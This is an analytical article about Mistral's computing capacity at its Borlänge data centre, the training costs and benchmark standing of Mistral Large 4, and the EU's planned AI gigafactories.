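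Research takes up a large part of AI developers' computing. Before the final training run, a developer tests new ideas on smaller models, and most of them fail. It then has to check that the successful ones work at a larger scale, and it may abandon a big run halfway. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development, and that only a minority of the research money went into the final training of models it released. This research produces better algorithms, and a company with more GPUs can try more ideas each month. A cheap final run therefore depends partly on earlier spending on research.

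Training also continues after a model has learned from its text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing software, and the developer adjusts it according to the results. Mistral says three more weeks of this raised its newest model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 28 to 41 per cent. The model has to generate huge numbers of attempts, and each one uses GPU time.

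The company also needs enough machines to serve its users at the busiest hour of the day. Unlike a training run, this work continues for as long as customers keep paying.

Producing or reading one token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word, takes about two operations for each active parameter. Mistral's largest model has 49 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 100 billion operations. A coding agent may process several million tokens on one task. At five million tokens per task, 100,000 programmers who each gave it 20 tasks a day would require roughly 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Systems can avoid some of this computation by storing text they have already processed, but their utilisation is much lower when they serve users than when they train models.

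At Borlänge, all these uses would compete for the same 7,400 GPUs, along with any customers who rent the machines directly. Mistral would earn no revenue from the site in any month when it used the whole site for a training run.

### Where Mistral Large 4 stands

Mistral Large 4, the company's latest flagship model, gives an idea of what Mistral can do with a cluster smaller than the one in Borlänge. Mistral launched a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network. It has about a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for each token, so it costs much less to run than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters.

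According to Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026), Mistral trained Mistral Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs in its own European data centres. 蕃新聞's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) reports 4,000 GPUs and about two months of training. Depending on the number format and utilisation, the training run comes to between 1 and 4 × 10²⁵ operations, or 10–40% of 10²⁶. At the same utilisation, the Borlänge data centre could repeat it in about nine days in FP8 or nineteen in BF16.

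The independent benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave the preview 38 points on its general index, well behind the leaders and 64th out of 225 models. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, notes that it was the best model from outside the United States and China, but that open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek scored higher.

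Three weeks later Artificial Analysis changed its index, and Large 4 fell to 25 points while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). In the new version, 60 per cent of the tests are private or have secret answers, so developers cannot prepare their models for them as easily. Twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, so Mistral's fall was typical. These falls suggest that the older index understated the gap between open models and the best closed ones.

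Both scores are for the preview. The version that Mistral released at the end of October is better, at least at programming. It scored 48 per cent on Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, level with the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, while using 47 per cent fewer tokens per task. Using fewer tokens can lower bills for customers who pay per token. It also increases what Borlänge can handle, because a model that needs half as many tokens can serve about twice as many tasks on the same machines.

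Mistral's other claims are less solid. It says Large 4 leads open models in defensive security, but in its own chart of the Artificial Analysis results, Large 4 scores 51 per cent, behind Chinese models from DeepSeek (57) and Xiaomi (56). Large 4 leads GLM-5.3 by one point on Terminal-Bench. Mistral also published a blind comparison of programming work in which human judges preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78 per cent of cases.

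LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) also finds that the preview cannot rival Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and calls its running cost its biggest weakness. Mistral has since made the model use fewer tokens, so that criticism may apply less to the final version.

### Does Mistral need to match American spending?

One reading of these numbers is that Mistral can no longer catch the leading AI companies. Those companies can run more experiments, train larger models and replace their chips sooner, and they use their current models to help build the next ones. Mistral's best model is 33 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the newer index. Borlänge will add one useful cluster in 2027, but by then the leaders will have advanced further.

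Chinese developers have worked for years under American limits on the chips they can buy, yet several of their open models beat Large 4 on the general index. Few of these developers publish how much computing power they use, so some may have had more than Mistral. Even so, a shortage of GPUs is unlikely to be the only reason for Mistral's position, and more GPUs may not be enough to change it.

On the other reading, Mistral is in a different business and needs far less infrastructure. A bank that wants to sort documents, check contracts or search its own files may not need the strongest model. It may care more about where its data goes, what each answer costs and whether it can adapt the model. Most of Mistral's customers also run its models on machines that Mistral didn't have to buy, an advantage that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly lack because they don't release their weights.

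Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. For those customers, the fair comparison is with other models they can download. Among those, Large 4 is competitive in programming and, unlike Chinese and American models, has a European owner.

This is the more convincing account of what Borlänge is for, and it fits what Mensch said in Stockholm about serving enterprises. Its weak point is that businesses are starting to buy agents that work on their own for hours. An assistant that summarises a report can be somewhat worse than the best and still be useful, but an agent's small errors build up over a long task, and a customer may gladly pay several times as much for one that finishes the job. If most of the money moves to such agents, Mistral will have to stay fairly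 close to the leaders even to sell to European companies.

Free Chinese models also compete with Mistral. A European bank can run GLM-5.3 on its own servers, which leaves Mistral to earn its money from service, custom work and customers who don't want a Chinese model.

Twenty-three megawatts is probably enough to train a better successor to Large 4 and to serve a good number of businesses, though not to do both at full speed. It is not enough to keep up with research at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whatever number format Mistral uses. Mistral's other planned sites would narrow that gap somewhat if the company can fund them.

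### The EU's AI gigafactories

The European Union has its own plan to close the gap. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for four AI gigafactories, the EU's name for data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. In April the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan raised the number to as many as five. Public and private investors are to fund the gigafactories jointly, for shared use by researchers, start-ups and industry.

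By June 2025 the European Commission had received 76 gigafactory proposals from 16 countries. But the EU had to change the rules of EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing body, before it could fund them, and the member states adopted that change only in January 2026. No gigafactory is running yet. A large data centre usually takes about two years to build, so any site that won funding in 2026 would probably open after Mistral's in Borlänge.

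€20 billion is nearly 17 times the Borlänge investment and about 12 days of capital expenditure at the four American companies. Split among five sites, it comes to €4 billion each, which would not buy 100,000 of the newest chips. If racks took 69 per cent of the money, as in Foxconn's estimate, and cost $9.1 million each, a site could buy about 26,000 Rubin GPUs, three and a half times the estimate for Borlänge. Those GPUs would still outperform 100,000 H100s in FP8, so a site could have far fewer chips than promised and still provide the computing power expected from 100,000 chips in early 2025.

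A gigafactory of that size could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in FP8 in six to ten days. Anyone who thinks Europe must compete at the frontier would consider this a start but far too little, because American developers can use comparable or larger clusters all year without having to share them with universities and other companies.

Shared machines make more sense for a supplier of efficient models. Mistral needs a very large cluster only occasionally, so it could book time on a gigafactory for its biggest runs and use Borlänge to serve customers. But the gigafactory could also sell computing at publicly subsidised prices to the European businesses Mistral hopes to attract to Mistral Compute.
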